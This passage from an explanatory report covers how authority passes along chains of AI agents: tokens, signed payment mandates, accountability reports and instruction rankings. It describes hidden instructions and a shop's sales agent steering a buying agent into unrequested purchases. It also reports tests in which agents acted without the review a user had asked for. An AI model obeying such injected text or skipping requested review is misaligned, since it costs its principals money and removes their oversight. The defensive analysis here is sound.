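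He recommends testing this with three runs that begin with the same login. In the first, the designated person approves the request and Emily can open the dashboard. In the second, the agent tries to grant access directly and nothing changes. In the third, the confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again, which should still leave only one request. A company could adapt these runs to purchases by checking whether a hidden instruction changes what the shop delivers or who pays.

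A narrow task reduces the harm from a confused deputy but doesn't remove it. If the buying agent can spend €2,400 at two shops, a hidden instruction could still lead it to send the chairs to a stranger. Specifying the only permitted delivery address in the credential would prevent that, although the agent might still choose bad chairs.

An agent that serves several people also has to keep their authority separate. Ibrahim and Li's three requirements don't cover who made the current request. Suppose one buying agent works for Ines and her colleague Tom, and only Tom may see a confidential price list. When the agent looks for the list on Ines's behalf, the request meets all three requirements because Tom has permission, he has delegated to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right department. The agent gets access, and Ines may learn the prices. A designer could avoid this by giving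 the agent a separate identity for each person, or by adding the requester's name to each session and checking it.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

A service can check who made a request only if the request identifies both the person and the agent. Most online services manage access with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to data at another. For example, a calendar service can read a traveller's itinerary from an airline without learning her password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth assumes the user is present to consent and the request takes a single step from one service to another. Developers who use OAuth unchanged for agents tend to either let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a broad, permanent key. If the agent reuses Ines's token, the shop can't distinguish it from her.

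Jones, Nadalin and colleagues provide part of the answer in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020). An agent presents a token to an authorization server and receives a new one for the next service. The new token can let the agent impersonate the user, in which case the agent doesn't appear in it, or it can record a delegation. A delegation token has a field for the user and an "act" field for the agent acting on her behalf.

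When the assistant hands over to the buying agent, a further exchange can place the assistant's name inside the buying agent's "act" field. The token then lists Ines, the buying agent and the assistant. But according to a draft submitted to the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards), the standard includes earlier agents for information only. The shop has no standard way to confirm that the assistant was part of the chain or that no other agent is missing from it.

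*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the list of agents in a chain. Its six versions differ in whether the chain is only declared or also verified, and in whether the recipient sees all the agents, some of them or only the current one. Hiding agents can keep a business's suppliers secret from its customers, but it gives the recipient less to check. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related problem, the lack of a consistent way for different kinds of token to represent an agent acting for someone else.

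A token also needs to describe what the agent may do. Ordinary OAuth permissions are broad, such as "read access to the user's profile". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) lets a request specify the action, the amount and the recipient. One of its examples is a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. The assistant could use this format to request authority for one order of chairs. The format doesn't determine whether Ines may authorise such an order, so the company has to decide that and the payment system has to enforce it.

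*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) combines these elements using three tokens. The first is the ordinary login token that identifies the user. The second describes the agent, including its known limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two and contains the limits on what the agent may do, an expiry time and, if needed, an address where services can check whether the token has been revoked. A shop that trusts the identity provider can then verify that this agent is acting for this person within these limits.

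Few people would want to write such limits in a formal language. South and colleagues propose that the user describe them in ordinary words, then check the formal rules that a language model produces from the description. They leave the reliability of this translation to future work, and a user who approves the rules without reading them closely may miss a mistake. South and colleagues recommend restricting resources, such as folders, accounts and websites, because software can list and block these reliably. Tasks are harder to restrict. Software can confine an agent to two shops, but it can't easily tell whether a purchase counts as furnishing a meeting room.

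Tokens and graphs suit different parts of the chain. Ibrahim and Li assume that every agent's actions pass through one trusted service, which is realistic within a company. An outside shop is unlikely to consult a customer's graph before each sale, so it needs a credential it can check itself. Ibrahim and Li allow for this by letting their service base decisions on facts that arrive in tokens.

### Signed mandates for payments

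The last link in Ines's purchase is the payment. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which signed statements called mandates authorise an agent to buy something for a person. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked payment mandate for paying for it, each with a receipt. For Ines's order, the checkout mandate would cover the 12 chairs and the payment mandate the €2,280. If Ines later denied authorising the order, the company and the shop could use the mandates as evidence.

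In April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The version Google released at the same time supports payments when no human is present. The user authorises her instructions in advance, and the agent completes the purchase later on its own. This suits purchases such as concert tickets that go on sale at midnight, but it makes the instructions more important, since she won't see the final order before the agent pays.

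Two months earlier, Tomašev and colleagues had welcomed mandates as a way to cap what a principal can lose, but noted that AP2 didn't check the quality of the work, hold money until delivery or provide a way to recover a payment. A mandate can prove that Ines agreed to pay for 12 chairs, but not that 12 good chairs arrived.

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a stricter check before payment. Software tests each transaction against eight rules, including a limit per transaction, a total budget, a list of approved recipients and a review of the first payment to anyone new. If a payment fails any rule, the software refers it to the owner. The software reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself, so a compromised agent can't pass off a €2,000 payment as €20. This guarantee holds only if the software is the agent's only route to the signing key, as Wang acknowledges.

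Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions automatically while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones, and to add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment. These are hypotheses, with a plan for testing them. The software passes 208 tests of its own code, which is evidence that the parts work as designed but not that they prevent theft.

The proposals and standards for passing on authority are at very different stages:

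| Mechanism | What it adds to the chain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | The names of the user and the current agent | IETF Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Authority for a specific action | IETF Proposed Standard since May 2023 |
| Prasad and colleagues' actor chains | A list of earlier agents that services can check | Draft of June 2026, expires 17 December 2026 |
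| McGuinness's actor profile | A consistent way to represent agents in tokens | Draft of April 2026, expires 1 November 2026 |
| South and colleagues' delegation token | A signed link between a user, an agent and its limits | Research proposal of January 2025 |
| Ibrahim and Li's graph | Live checks and revocation along the chain | Research framework with published code and speed tests |
| AP2 | Signed evidence of what the user authorised | Version 0.2, with further work in FIDO groups |

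Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and many drafts never become standards. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard could trace a chain of several agents back to the original person in a way every service in the chain could verify. AP2 has many partners, but in July 2026 Lumar, a company that assesses websites' readiness for agents, still classed it as in early pilots and found no verified third-party production use.

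### Reports that pass back up the chain

Credentials pass authority down the chain, but Ines also needs information passed back up. She can't watch the buying agent directly, and the assistant may withhold the name of the supplier it uses. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent be accountable for the one below it.

If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, B checks C's work and signs a report on it. The report might state that C finished its part using five hours of computing time, with a quality score of 0.87. B sends the report to A along with its own results. A then checks B's work and whether B properly verified C's. The same procedure applies at every link of a longer chain, so each agent only has to inspect its immediate contractor.

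The signature proves that B made the report, but B may have checked badly or lied to hide its poor choice of contractor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that a trusted third party certify B's checking procedures. Honest errors can also build up. Suppose a fault at the bottom of the chain must pass three checkers, each of which misses 10% of the faults that reach it. If their mistakes are independent, the fault gets through all three 0.1% of the time. If the upper two only confirm that a signed report exists, it gets through 10% of the time.

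Agents would also need a standard way to send the reports. Tomašev and colleagues note that A2A has no standard field for a chain of signatures or a proof that the work is complete. They suggest adding a field where the delegator specifies the evidence it requires, such as a signed test log. An agent that can't supply this evidence would decline the task before starting.

### Questioning a request before passing it on

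Reports reveal a mistake only after an agent has made it. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to stop bad requests as they pass down the chain. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders an employee carries out without thinking about them. They argue that a language model's zone includes almost any request that doesn't trigger its safety training. A slightly wrong instruction can therefore pass unquestioned through every agent in a long chain.

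Suppose Ines asks for chairs "like the ones upstairs", and the assistant doesn't know which floor she means. It could ask her, or it could guess. If it guessed wrong, the buying agent would receive a precise order for the wrong chairs and have little reason to doubt it. The first agent in a chain is often best placed to question an instruction, because later agents may see only a version with the ambiguity removed.

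A longer chain gives more agents a chance to object, but this helps only if they notice different things. If three agents each independently notice 30% of doubtful requests, 34% of those requests get past all three. If the agents run on the same model and notice exactly the same requests, 70% get through. Tomašev and colleagues list reliance on a few models among the main risks to networks of agents.

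An agent at the end of the chain may also see too little of a project to know that it should object. A criminal can divide a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent and give them to different agents. Passing on the purpose along with the task would help agents ask honest principals better questions, but a dishonest principal could invent a purpose.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a conceptual framework, and Wang criticises it for offering neither an implementation nor empirical validation. It also calls for agents to question unclear requests, but Trinh and colleagues' tests showed that current models often lack this ability.

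### Whose instructions an agent should follow

A credential limits what an agent can do but doesn't determine whose instructions it should follow within those limits. Suppose the buying agent is about to pay €2,280 when the shop's sales agent tells it to add a warranty for €100. The total would be below the €2,400 limit, so the payment system would accept it. The buying agent has to recognise that the shop isn't entitled to tell it what to buy.

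AI developers publish rankings for such conflicts and train their models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's rules first, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. By default, text from tools, web pages and quoted documents has no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in it as information. This would apply to the sales agent's message if it reached the buying agent through a tool. A developer or user can still give such a source some authority, for example by telling the agent to follow a particular checklist.

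Anthropic's January 2026 constitution names Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on its models) and users as the model's principals. The model should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict. Other agents in a conversation are not principals unless they fill one of these roles. An orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its subagents, and their replies to it count as information. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, the model should treat the message only as a report that someone approved.

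Under either ranking, the buying agent should ignore the demand for a warranty unless it has reason to think that the assistant or Ines would want one. But a chain can weaken this protection. If the assistant reads the demand on the shop's website and includes it in its instructions, the buying agent receives it from its own principal, and the demand gains authority it didn't have on the website. To prevent this, each agent would have to track where an instruction came from, and current message formats don't require that.

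Models have also been unreliable at following such rankings. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark with nine kinds of task, tested whether models put higher-ranking instructions first. All of them did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Those models are now old, and the conflicts arose within a single model's input, so the results don't measure how reliably several agents follow a ranking. Newer agents don't always obey even a single principal. In the *PersonaCUABench* tests, they sometimes acted without checking with a user who had asked to review the action first.

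An agent with a good ranking therefore still needs the payment limit, which caps the loss if it follows an instruction it should have ignored. South and colleagues similarly consider permissions in ordinary language useful for guiding an agent but too unreliable to be its only restriction.

### Who answers when every agent kept to its limits

Suppose the chairs are too low for the table. Ines had asked for furniture that suited the room. The assistant asked the buying agent for 12 chairs at less than €200 each. The buying agent chose the cheapest, which the shop won't take back, and the shop delivered what it had sold. Nobody exceeded a limit or used an invalid credential, so the records contain no violation.

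Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule, an agent is accountable for the whole of any task it accepts and can't avoid this by blaming a subcontractor. Ines would therefore take her complaint to the assistant's provider, which could then seek compensation from the buying agent's operator. The rule keeps an agent answerable after it hands over its task, a point on which definitions of delegated commitments differ.

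The provider would probably have no claim, because the buying agent supplied what the assistant had requested. The assistant made the mistake, because fulfilling the request it sent was not enough to fulfill the request it had received. If the assistant had included the table's height and the buying agent had ignored it, the provider would have a claim. If Ines had never made the height available to the assistant, she would be partly responsible.

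Even a valid claim may not recover the whole loss. The assistant's provider might owe Ines's company €2,280, while its contract with the buying agent's operator limits compensation to €500. The provider would then bear the other €1,780, even if the buying agent had caused the whole problem. A provider that foresees this will either choose its contractors more carefully or exclude such losses from its contract with the customer, so the customer bears them.

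Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to keep responsibility from disappearing in a long chain. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get renewed authority from the person. The choice can depend on the amount at risk. If 1% of purchases go wrong and each failure loses €2,000, accepting liability costs the provider an average of €20 per purchase. The agent should stop and ask when asking would prevent most of that loss and cost less than it saves.

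Asking a person doesn't automatically make her responsible. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control over the outcome takes the blame for it. Ines would be in that position if she approved an order that listed a model number but not the height.

Signed mandates and delegation records make it easier to establish what each party authorised. They are less useful for deciding what an agent should have noticed, for example whether a competent buying agent would have asked about the table. Existing research offers little help, since the automated methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested in 2025 usually did not identify the step that caused a failure. The parties could agree in advance on the checks each agent must make, and treat a missing check as a breach even if the agent stayed within its spending limit.

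Compensation that passes from one contract to the next may not reach people outside the chain. If the buying agent leaks the home address of an employee who was due to receive a chair, she may have no contract with the assistant's provider, the buying agent's operator or the shop, and would then have to rely on data protection law.
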